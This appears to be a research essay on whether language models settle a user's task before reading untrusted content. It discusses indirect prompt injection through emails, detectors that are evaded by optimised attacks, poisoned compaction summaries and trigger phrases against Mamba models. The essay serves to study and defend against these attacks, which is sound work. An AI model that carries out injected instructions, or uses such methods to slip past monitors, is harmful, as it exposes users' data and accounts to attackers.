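# Whether Language Models Commit to a Task Before Reading Untrusted Text

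## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build them into assistants that read mail, search the web and operate other software for a user. Suppose a user asks such an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. Most of the email is about a late delivery, but near the end the sender tells the assistant to forward an invoice to an outside address. The assistant should only write the summary, since that is all the user asked for, but assistants sometimes follow instructions like the sender's.

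The user's request is trusted text because it comes from someone entitled to instruct the model. The email is untrusted text because its author has no such authority, though the model has to read it to do the job. The model reads the request before the email. The question is whether it has already settled on summarising when it reaches the email and, if so, whether anything it settled by then still governs what it does after reading the line about the invoice.

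### Indirect prompt injection

The line about the invoice is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in untrusted text so that a model reading it will carry them out. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the attack under that name and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant and only has to leave text where the assistant will find it.

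Attackers already do this by email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports several cases from the security company Barracuda, including an invoice email with hidden instructions for any AI summarising the message to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI has also described a hypothetical case, covered by CyberScoop, that is very similar to the invoice example. A user asks an agent (a model that takes actions through software) to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent comes across a malicious email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

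Databases can keep instructions apart from data. A program that looks up a customer can send the database its command and the customer's name separately, so that nothing typed into the name field can act as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that language models have no equivalent. Developers join their own instructions and the outside content into one prompt, and the model uses all of it to predict what comes next. When the task is to summarize an email, they can't leave the email out, because the model needs both it and the request. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the vulnerability to prompt injection to the same practice, and to the lack of any reliable way to keep the two kinds of text apart once they share a context.

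*On Task, Off Track* (2026) marks that boundary by writing the input as a pair, x = (t, u), where t holds the user's request and the applicable system instructions, and u holds the untrusted content. Text in u may supply facts and even guidance for doing the task, but it cannot authorise a departure from t. So the email may affect what the summary says, but it may not change the task from summarising to forwarding. The separation exists only in the notation, because the model receives t and u run together.

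### From the email to the assistant's action

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A Llama model mentioned in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise the vector. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. The activations can be pictured as a grid with one activation in each cell. The tokens run from left to right, with the request on the left and the email on the right, and the layers run from bottom to top.

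Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. A restriction called the causal mask lets the computation at each token use information from that token and earlier ones, but not later ones. The activations over "invoice" can therefore carry information about "summarise", but not the other way round. The final input token, at the right-hand edge of the grid, is the last one the model processes before it begins its answer or next action. From the top activation at that token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. It then appends that token to the input and runs again. Forwarding an email starts the same way as summarising one, because an assistant operates its mail software by writing commands in tokens.

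Chat formats also label each stretch of text with its role: system, user, assistant or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the user label should mark text that needs a response, while the tool label should mark outside content that the model can use but must never obey. A fetched email would normally get the tool label. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level and sets out how the model should resolve conflicts between instructions. But the labels are themselves tokens in the same stream, and any effect they have on the model comes from training. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge a passage's role by how it sounds instead of by its label, which they call role confusion.

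Researchers have two main ways of examining the grid. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. To build a probe for the task, a researcher could collect activations from many requests to summarise and many requests to translate, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new wordings. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the task, but the model may not use that information.

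Researchers use activation patching to test whether particular activations affect a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change in that context. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else.

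Probing and patching can disagree. A probe may read something that has no effect on the output, or miss something that does. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) reports an example of the second. It compared runs that differed in the channel through which a text arrived, and the model's first output token differed in 6 of 50 cases. Patching at layers 48 and 64 switched five of the six to the attacker's token, and the opposite patch restored the harmless token in all six. Yet a linear probe could not read the signal at those layers. Six cases are very few, but they are a reason not to treat a failed probe as proof that a model has no record of something.

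### Three senses of early commitment

The claim that "the model commits to the task before it reads the email" can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

In the weak sense, a model commits to a task if it has encoded the task before the email begins. A probe could show this by distinguishing "summarise" from "translate" at the last token of the request. This requirement is undemanding, since a model that held no trace of the request by that point could hardly act on it later.

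In the middle sense, the task stays readable. The causal mask prevents the email from changing the activations over the request, so we would learn nothing new by finding the task there again. The informative positions are the tokens inside the email and after it, especially the final input token. If a probe still decodes "summarise" at these positions once the line about the invoice is in the context, the task has stayed readable.

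Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Get my drift?*. They recorded activations at the last token of the input twice, first when the model had processed only the user's task and again when it had also processed a document. Using the difference between the two, a simple classifier could tell documents with an injected instruction from clean ones, scoring at least 0.99 on all six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the distance between the two sets of activations was about the same whether or not the model went on to carry out the injected instruction. So the activations can reveal that a document contains another instruction, but the distance between them is little help in predicting which instruction the model will follow. A shift in the activations also doesn't mean that the original task can no longer be read from them, since both instructions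 could be readable at once.

The strong sense is that what the model settled before the email determines what it does afterwards. In the notation above, the wording of the summary depends on both t and u, but whether the assistant summarises at all depends on t alone. (Some requests make this less tidy. Had the user said "forward any invoice the supplier asks for", the email would rightly affect the action, and the thing to settle in advance would be that rule.)

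Showing that a model commits to a task before reading untrusted text takes two kinds of evidence. The first comes from swapping activations. A researcher takes a run in which the user asked for a summary and replaces the activations over the request with those from a run in which the user asked for a translation, leaving the email unchanged. If the assistant now translates, the state over the request influences the action. But the swap would also work if the model determined its task only at the final input token, after reading everything, because attention there can reach both the request and the invoice line. The second kind of evidence is therefore that the action stays the same when the email changes, including when an attacker has tuned the email against that particular model.

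Good behaviour without the swap is also ambiguous. In *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish between executing an injected line, processing it as data, and ignoring it. In the invoice example, the assistant might forward the invoice, write a summary that mentions the request to forward it, or write a summary that omits the request. Most tests count both summaries as successful resistance. Only the summary that mentions the request shows that the model handled it as part of the email, and even that doesn't show when the model settled on summarising.

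Existing evidence suggests that a task can be readable from a model's activations even where those activations can't make the model do the task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave models worked examples of simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, with no attacker involved. Probes could identify the task throughout the context, but only activations at certain tokens, notably the colon just before the answer, made a model do the task when copied into a prompt without the examples. If something similar holds for the email request, the model might represent the task in a readable form throughout the email but form the representation that makes it do the task only at the end, after reading the invoice line.

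### Early in the sequence and early in the layers

Studies of prompt injection use "early" in two easily confused ways. Early in the sequence means at tokens before the email, which are to its left on the grid. Early in the layers means near the bottom of the grid, at any token, including those after the email. The question about commitment concerns order in the sequence, but much of the most striking evidence concerns order in the layers.

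*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of its main results under the heading "Model knows early, acts late". In a 36-layer Qwen model, a probe could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Patching did little up to layer 18 and had its largest effect at layer 24, where it reversed the model's compliance with the attack in about nine cases out of ten. All the patches were at the last token of the prompt, when the model already had the whole attack in its context. "Early" therefore refers to the lower layers, and the result doesn't show whether the model had committed to anything before the attack began.

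Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, use an example similar to the invoice one: the user wants an email summarised, and the email asks for a database to be deleted. At the final input token, probes could distinguish commands that were instructions from commands that were data. The researchers also patched activations at that token along the difference between the average activation for instructions and the average for data, a direction they estimated without using the probes. The probes succeeded at lower layers than those where patching changed the model's choice of tool. They note that this ordering is "across network depth, not reasoning steps". Li and colleagues instead compare one token with another, so their "when" refers to position in the sequence.

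The email cannot affect the activations of a token in the request at any layer. At the final input token, it can affect every activation except the initial vector that enters the stack. Because layer and token position are independent in this respect, a finding about layers at the final token, however precise, cannot show what the model had settled earlier in the sequence.

### What a strong commitment would be worth

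Most resistance to injected instructions depends on the model detecting something about them. According to Ye and colleagues, the model may perceive that the text came from a tool and so has no authority, or it may recognise an attack familiar from its training. Recognition is brittle because an attacker can always reword the attack, and David C makes the same objection to filters that block known phrases. Perceiving the source would work against new wordings, but only if the model identifies the source correctly.

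Commitment in the strong sense would be a third way, which their account leaves out. The model would have to identify the user's request as a request, but it would not have to recognise the invoice line as an attack, because nothing in the email could affect which task it carries out. That would come close to the protection databases get from receiving commands and values separately. However, the amount of protection would depend on how narrow the task is. The hidden text that Barracuda found asked the assistant to put a false item in the summary, and a model firmly committed to "summarise this email" could still do that.

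Commitment in the weaker senses does not guarantee such resistance. Even if the model has encoded the user's task, or a probe can still read it at the end, the model may follow the injected task instead. A monitor can use these readable states, but it has to recognise attacks, and attackers can adapt to evade it. When Wen and colleagues built a detector on their best layer and then optimised an attack against it, the share of attacks it caught fell from 100% to 48%, with the false alarm rate held at 5%.

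A strong commitment might also help the model keep content that current defences often lose. If the invoice line cannot change the task, the model does not need to drop it from the summary. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings, and the combinations that resisted injected instructions better usually lost more of the content that the task required.

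## What the transformer's design fixes and what it leaves open

The causal mask prevents the email from changing the activations over the user's request, no matter how the model was trained or how skilled the attacker is. But it doesn't determine whether the model then writes a summary or a command to forward the invoice.

### Why the email cannot change the request's activations

Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is and on its position, counted from the left. The request's tokens therefore start with the same vectors whatever email follows.

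Each layer then updates these vectors. In the attention step, it computes three further vectors from each activation: a query, a key and a value. It scores how relevant token j is to token i by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing by a constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every token later than i. The layer converts the scores, written s, into weights that add up to one:

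weight of i on j = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens also add nothing to the softmax denominator. If they did, a later token could reduce the attention weights among earlier tokens. Token i receives the sum of the values of tokens 1 to i, each multiplied by its weight, and the rest of the layer processes each token separately.

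Each request token's update uses only tokens at or before it, all of which belong to the request. So if two runs enter a layer with the same vectors over the request, they also leave it with the same vectors over the request. They enter the first layer with the same vectors, so by induction they match at every layer. If hᵢ(t, u) is the activation of request token i at some layer, then hᵢ(t, u) = hᵢ(t, u′) for any two pieces of untrusted text u and u′. Pustovit (2026) proves this by the same induction in *Knowledge Packs*, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls it causal prefix invariance.

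Companies that run language models save a lot of computing this way. As a model processes a prompt, the software stores each token's keys and values in a key-value cache, since these are all that later tokens use from earlier ones. If another prompt begins with the same tokens, the software can reuse that part of the cache. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a guide to this feature in vLLM, a program for running models, says that it "won't change model outputs". vLLM identifies each stored block by the tokens in it and the tokens before it, regardless of what comes after.

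Pustovit tested the equality by storing the keys and values for reference paragraphs, adding a question, and comparing the answer with one from a single pass over the whole text. The answers were identical for all 700 questions, 500 on Qwen3-8B and 200 on Llama-3.1-8B. In a similar test, Zhang's *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) found that next-token scores differed by at most 0.02, the size of difference that hardware rounding produces, and that the chosen tokens matched all 24 times.

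The equality requires the same tokens, not just the same words. When Pustovit stored the paragraphs without the chat format's markers, accuracy fell by about six percentage points because the model was processing a different sequence.

The derivation also holds for a model with random weights. So it shows that an attacker can't erase what the model encoded at the request's tokens, but not that the model encoded anything useful there.

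### Why the answer can still change

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) splits the attention output at the final input token into a sum over trusted tokens and a sum over untrusted ones.

Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. To illustrate what the untrusted part can do, suppose that in one head the final input token's attention scores are 2 for the request, 1 for the ordinary data in the email and 3 for the injected line about the invoice, treating each as a single token.

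| | Score | exp(score) | Weight without the injected line | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted request | 2 | 7.39 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary data | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Injected line | 3 | 20.09 | – | 0.67 |

The injected line cuts the request's weight from 0.73 to 0.24 only by adding 20.09 to the sum in the denominator. The request's own activations, and the key and value computed from them, are unchanged.

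The head's output also depends on the values. Suppose the request has a value of +1 (favouring summarising), the injected line −1 (favouring forwarding), and the ordinary data 0. The output drops from 0.73 to 0.245 − 0.665 = −0.42, which favours forwarding. But if the model has learned to treat the injected line as just more of the email, so that its value is also 0, the output is 0.245, which still favours summarising even though the request has lost the same amount of attention.

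Harmless text can also take attention away from the request. With ten ordinary tokens at a score of 1 and no attacker, the request's weight is only 0.21. Anyone who measures attention to detect attacks has to allow for this.

The example also keeps the request's score at 2, which a real model need not do. The request's keys can't change, but the query comes from the final input token, whose activation above the first layer already reflects the email. An email can therefore lower the request's score as well as compete with it for attention weight. The causal mask also allows, but doesn't require, a model to learn to raise the request's score when an injected line is present. The score would have to rise to about 4.1 to bring the request's weight back to 0.73.

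### Where even this guarantee lapses

The guarantee depends on the request coming first. If a user pastes in an email and types "summarise this" underneath, the request's tokens can attend to the email, so their activations depend on it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes the states a model computes for a passage on its own from those it computes for the same passage after other text. For this reason, Zhang limits exact reuse to the beginning of a prompt.

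Even when an agent starts with a trusted request, the guarantee covers only the text before the first untrusted token. The agent might read a web page and then receive a new message from the user, such as "book the cheaper one". The page can't affect the activations over the original request, but it can affect those over the new message and over any notes or plans the agent writes after reading the page.

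Long sessions can also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. The software then usually prompts the model to summarise the work so far and replaces the old context with the summary, a process called compaction. This discards the activations computed from the original request. The model computes new ones from the summary, which it wrote after reading the untrusted text, so that text can influence even how the summary words the task.

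*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what such summaries lose. In one test, coding agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the goal remained. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. After such a loss, an assistant might retain the task of summarising the email but not the user's instruction not to send anything.

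Those losses all happened without an attacker, but *Governance Decay* (2026) studies an attack that biases the summary so that it omits a legitimate constraint. Putting important rules in the system prompt is one partial remedy. In Salle and colleagues' set-up, the software placed the system prompt in the new context alongside the summary. The rules against cheating were in the user's message, so they survived only if the summary repeated them.

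Some software also deletes or compresses parts of the key-value cache to save memory. The model computes the request's activations as usual, but later tokens may not be able to use all of them. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that, in prompts with several instructions, deletion methods tend to remove much more from some instructions than from others, and that models then follow the affected instructions far less well. When Zhang stored a cache at half its normal size, only 16 of the next 32 tokens matched the original, though the text remained fluent.

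Other models don't have a strict causal mask. The method in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) lets tokens within one block of the prompt attend to each other in both directions, with the system prompt and the user's message as separate blocks. An email in the user's message could therefore affect how the model represents an earlier request in the same message, but not a request in the system prompt. Many diffusion language models, which fill in tokens out of order, also use attention in both directions, so their representations of earlier tokens depend on later ones, as *WeDLM* (2025) explains.

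Mamba and similar models replace attention with a memory of fixed size, which they update at each token. In simplified form:

new memory = A × old memory + B × new token

Here A and B depend on the new token. As with a transformer's activations, the memory at the end of the request doesn't depend on what follows. But that memory isn't available when the model processes later tokens, because only the latest version is passed on. If the tokens of the email make A small, little of the request will be left in memory. Ten tokens that each halve the old memory would leave less than a thousandth of it.

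Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, showed that short trigger phrases can have this effect. They gave models abstracts of scientific papers, then a trigger and more abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first set. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba-2.8b scored 0.24 without a trigger and an average of 0.09 across seven triggers, a drop of 62%. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, scored at least 0.98 throughout. The transformer trained on the same data as Mamba is a poor comparison because it scored only 0.03 without a trigger.

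Jamba-1.7-Mini combines the two designs, and seven-eighths of its blocks are Mamba. It withstood the seven plain-language triggers but collapsed under some that Le Mercier and colleagues optimised using a model's internal states. Putting a trigger before an ordinary prompt injection also made the injection more likely to succeed against Jamba.

### Whether models store information for later use

In an ordinary transformer, the request's activations stay available to later tokens, but they may or may not contain anything the model prepared for later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why a model's activations often contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that doesn't help it predict the next token but will be useful for later ones. In breadcrumbs, what the model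 computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. Ordinary training adjusts what a model computes at each token to reduce its errors both there and at later tokens. Myopic training blocks the adjustments that come from later errors. A myopic model can still use what it computed at earlier tokens, but its training never rewards it for preparing for later ones. The performance gap between ordinary and myopic models therefore measures pre-caching.

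The first experiment used an artificial task that called for preparation. At each step, the model received a random number x and usually had to return it. With probability p, it instead had to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. This is easy for a two-layer model that computes each sine as the number arrives, and probes showed that ordinary models did so. Their error ranged from 0.003 to 0.096 depending on p. The myopic models' error ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, and a model that always answered zero would score 1.26. Ordinary models prepared the sines even when p was 0.01, at which a given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed.

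Pre-caching mattered much less for ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. But in the Pythia family, with models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

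Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added another explanation. A transformer uses the same parameters at every token, so if it learns a computation that helps at one token, it may also perform it at others. They also found a larger role for pre-caching in small models trained on children's stories, where blocking it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could still read parts of speech about as well, so the models didn't seem to need pre-caching for simple syntax. In the much larger Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, features with relatively large effects on later tokens contributed less than others to predicting those tokens in advance, which Rofin and colleagues regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

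Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for plans in Qwen3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They counted an internal representation as a plan only if it caused a later word and also shaped the words leading up to it. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model represented "accountant" before it wrote "an", and removing that representation made "an" less likely. The smallest models always chose "a". With rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that models mostly planned only a short way ahead on text generated from a formal grammar, but planned further ahead when they had to find a path between two points.

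*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports the result closest to the email question, in a study of rhyme. After models read the first line of a couplet, their activations at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme. Yet most of the open models, including every Qwen3 size up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 size up to 70 billion, kept relying on the last word of the first line as they wrote the second. Similarly, an assistant's plan to summarise an email might be readable in its activations by the end of the request, but the assistant might still rely on the words of the request when it answers. By then, it can also attend to the injected line.

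None of these experiments included an attacker, and training for chat could change the results. Developers often train assistants only on errors in predicting the reply, not the user's words. Such training can affect what a model computes while reading a request only because that computation helps predict later tokens in the reply, or because the same parameters process both the request and the reply.

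### Two arguments that separation is impossible

In 2026 two groups argued that ordinary language models cannot guarantee a separation between instructions and data. Pant and colleagues define a property called semantic-faithful control. It covers decisions such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. If two untrusted texts u and u′ mean the same thing, the model must make these decisions with exactly the same probabilities after reading either one:

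if u ≡ u′, then D(t, u) = D(t, u′)

D denotes the probabilities of the decisions, and t the trusted text. A model with a strong commitment would have this property for its choice of task, because if only the request determines whether the assistant summarises or forwards, rewording the email makes no difference. So a model that can't guarantee semantic-faithful control over that choice can't guarantee a strong commitment either. But such control isn't enough for a strong commitment, since an assistant that forwarded the invoice every time, however the email phrased the instruction, would satisfy the definition even though the email determined its task.

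The theorem applies to models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same layers and make their decisions from the resulting activations. It assumes that the architecture has no mechanism that both marks the source of text in a way an attacker can't forge and keeps the two kinds of text from interfering with each other. It also assumes that the model learns to ignore differences in wording only from a finite number of examples.

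The proof has three parts. First, even the best possible classifier that guesses from an activation whether the text was trusted will be wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). TV measures how much the activations for trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, so any overlap causes some errors. Second, attention brings untrusted content into the computation behind the decision, as in the numerical example. Third, the same message can be worded in endless ways, and correct behaviour on the wordings in the training data can't guarantee correct behaviour on all the others.

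The overlap is easy to show before the first layer, where a word like "the" has the same vector in the request and the email, apart from position. Higher up, the activations also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there. They support this with the distance between activations for system prompts and for user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, which on their measure was 0.61 at the bottom, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the top. But two sets of activations can be close together without overlapping, so these figures don't establish an overlap.

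The last step of the proof also doesn't follow. Pant and colleagues argue that the model can't guarantee equal decisions for a wording it never saw in training, then conclude that the decisions will differ for that wording. But a model can behave correctly in cases nobody has tested. Their argument supports the theorem as they state it, which is only about guarantees, but not their corollary that perfect prevention is impossible.

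Pant and colleagues tried five types of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The injections changed the length and framing of the answers. The researchers take these changes as evidence that untrusted text reaches the relevant computation, but acknowledge that the decision to refuse stayed the same.

The theorem does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, keep the parts that make decisions from attending to untrusted text, or leave the decisions to a program outside the model. Putting the request first prevents an attacker from inserting anything before it, but Pant and colleagues argue that this does not exempt a system from the theorem, because a token's position does not show who wrote it. Even if the model could identify the source of every token, the final input token would still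 take in content from the email.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They assume that the model receives trusted and untrusted text in a single stream of tokens, and that the system decides what counts as a command using only that text and the model's own computation. They argue that an attacker can then always write something that makes the model treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The theorem doesn't cover systems in which a trusted component outside the model verifies where each piece of text came from.

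They only sketch a proof. If the system judges text by its content, an attacker who controls that content can imitate whatever the system looks for. This is plausible, given that models often judge a passage's role by how it sounds. But the sketch assumes that a successful imitation always exists, which a full proof would have to show.

"Non-zero probability" is also very easy to satisfy. A model that samples from its full range of tokens gives each one some chance, so it would have a tiny probability of forwarding the invoice even if the email were blank. Many systems rule out very unlikely tokens, which removes this trivial case. Pant and colleagues' definition is similarly strict. An email would violate it by raising the probability of forwarding from one in a billion to two in a billion, if another wording of the same email did not. If the activations for trusted and untrusted text overlapped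 so little that TV was 0.999, the best classifier would be wrong only 0.05% of the time.

So neither argument implies that attacks will often succeed, and neither group claims this. Bhattarai and Vu say that not every deployment will be compromised, but they think a low rate isn't good enough, because even if only 5% of attacks succeed, a single success can leak someone's credentials. They also argue that better training won't solve the problem, since even a perfectly aligned model can't verify who wrote a token. That is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from training, but a model doesn't need proof of authorship to guess correctly almost every time.

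How much protection that gives depends on the attack success rate and on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At one in a million, that chance is 0.1%. A model with the lower rate is far safer to use, though neither rate guarantees safety. An attacker who learns from each failure could beat these odds, so estimates of the rate need to come from tests with adaptive attacks.

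## When a usable task representation forms

How easily an injected line can change a model's task may depend on when the model forms the state that makes it do that task. If the state is complete by the end of the request, the injected line has to overturn it, but if the model forms the state only just before acting, the line can influence it from the start.

### Copying a task from one run to another

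The main methods for finding such a state come from research on models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will usually answer "Yellow", although nobody has told it to name a colour. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that this happens in two stages at the last arrow. The lower layers condense the examples into a single activation, the task vector, and the upper layers apply it to "Corn":

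answer = f(x; θ(S))

Here S is the set of examples, x is the query ("Corn") and θ(S) is the task vector.

An ordinary run mixes the two stages, because the lower layers can also attend to the query and the upper layers to the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore used two runs. In the first, they followed the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the activation at the arrow after it at an intermediate layer. In the second, they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved one. Across 18 tasks, models with the task vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, compared with 10–20% when they had neither the vector nor the examples.

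They also tested the vector with conflicting examples. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list but the vector came from the task of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples put verbs into the past tense but the vector came from the task of adding "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. The upper layers could still attend to the examples, but the task representation at the final input token usually determined the output. In the email case, that token comes after the injected line.

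Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector out of attention heads. They first recorded each head's average output at the final input token, over many prompts with good examples of a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, which made the task hard to infer, and replaced one head's output at a time with its saved average. The head's score was the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

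effect of head a = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, a replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

They averaged these effects over all the tasks and kept the heads with the strongest average effects, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. To use it, they added it to the activation at the final input token of another prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers.

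On six tasks with no examples in the prompt, the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that each model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 68% of the time, up from 0.3%.

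Task vectors and function vectors are both transferable task representations, since they make a model do a task that its prompt does not state. Both methods extract these vectors from the final input token. The attention heads that Todd and colleagues selected attended mainly to the answers in the examples, so the model seems to form the task representation at the end of the prompt from earlier text.

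### A task that is readable almost everywhere and usable in few places

Li and colleagues asked where else in the prompt such a representation exists. They wrote their examples as question-and-answer pairs, each with the same format tokens: "Q", a colon, a line break, "A" and a second colon just before the answer. The 14 simple tasks included translating a word into French, picking the last of five words and counting the colours in a list. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated them on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

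They ran two tests on each kind of format token. In the first, they used a linear probe to predict the task from the token's activation, where guessing would be right 7% of the time. In the second, they copied the activation onto the same token in a prompt without examples and checked whether the model answered correctly. They searched for the layer where copying worked best for each kind of token.

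Once the prompt contained one complete example, the probe identified the task almost perfectly at every format token, but for most tasks copying had almost no effect except from the colon before the answer. The transferable representation appeared at that colon, faded, and reappeared at the corresponding colon in the next example. Li and colleagues call what the probe detects task identity, and describe it as inert because its presence doesn't make a model do the task.

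Li and colleagues checked whether the probe detected the task itself or only its vocabulary, since a prompt full of French words is easy to identify. They repeated the test on nine list tasks that drew on the same vocabulary, such as reversing a list or picking its first word, and the probe remained highly accurate.

More examples produced better task vectors. In 12 of the 14 tasks, the accuracy that the vector restored rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy as the number of examples went from 1 to 32. In the other two, both counting tasks, the Gemma models counted much better with 32 examples, but the vector restored less than half of that accuracy. Either the models had spread what they learned over several activations or a single patch couldn't restart the computation.

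Li and colleagues also combined different tasks in one prompt. Given "upper, Greece, artists", for example, a model had to answer "lower, Athens, artistes", giving the opposite of the first word, the capital of the second and the French for the third. A vector from the colon before the answer usually restored only the first subtask. For the later ones, the researchers patched the comma before each answer. Activations from the matching comma in a prompt with examples restored the next answer 20–46% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% for activations from the colon. When every part of an answer required the same operation, one vector sometimes worked for the whole answer.

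If assistants handle instructions in the same way, a model asked to "summarise this email and then archive it" might not fully form its representation of the second step until it has written the summary. An injected line that failed to change the first step could then still change the second. Li and colleagues suggest that people who steer or prompt models may need to reinstate the task at the boundaries between steps. But the causal mask does not protect a request that the user repeats after the email.

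The contrast between readable and transferable task information is less sharp than the main result suggests. Probes trained only on the other format tokens could identify the task at the colon before the answer, perfectly for most kinds of task and about 75–80% of the time for operations on lists. So the readable pattern is largely the same at both kinds of token, and the colon before the answer contains something more. For some tasks, copying activations from the colon after "Q" onto the same colon in another prompt had little effect, but copying them onto the colon before the answer partly restored the task.

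Li and colleagues also copied activations only from format tokens, so their experiment would have missed any usable task representation at the example answers. One could exist there, because the heads that Todd and colleagues found attended mostly to those answers.

### Whether instructions and examples produce the same representation

Users of an email assistant normally state the task instead of demonstrating it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to instructions such as "Provide the capital city for the given country". They tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 50 simple tasks, using instructions written by a larger Llama model.

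An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed other uninformative prompts to score the heads on. They tried strings of unrelated tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. For each model, they then built the vectors from the 20 heads with the strongest effects.

In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a bare question raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Written instructions worked much better, with the chat versions of the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models scoring 83% and 85%. Instruction vectors were more effective after chat training than before it. In the OLMo-2 family, which has a public version for each stage of training, the vectors became more effective after training on sample replies and again after training on preferences between replies. The final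 stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

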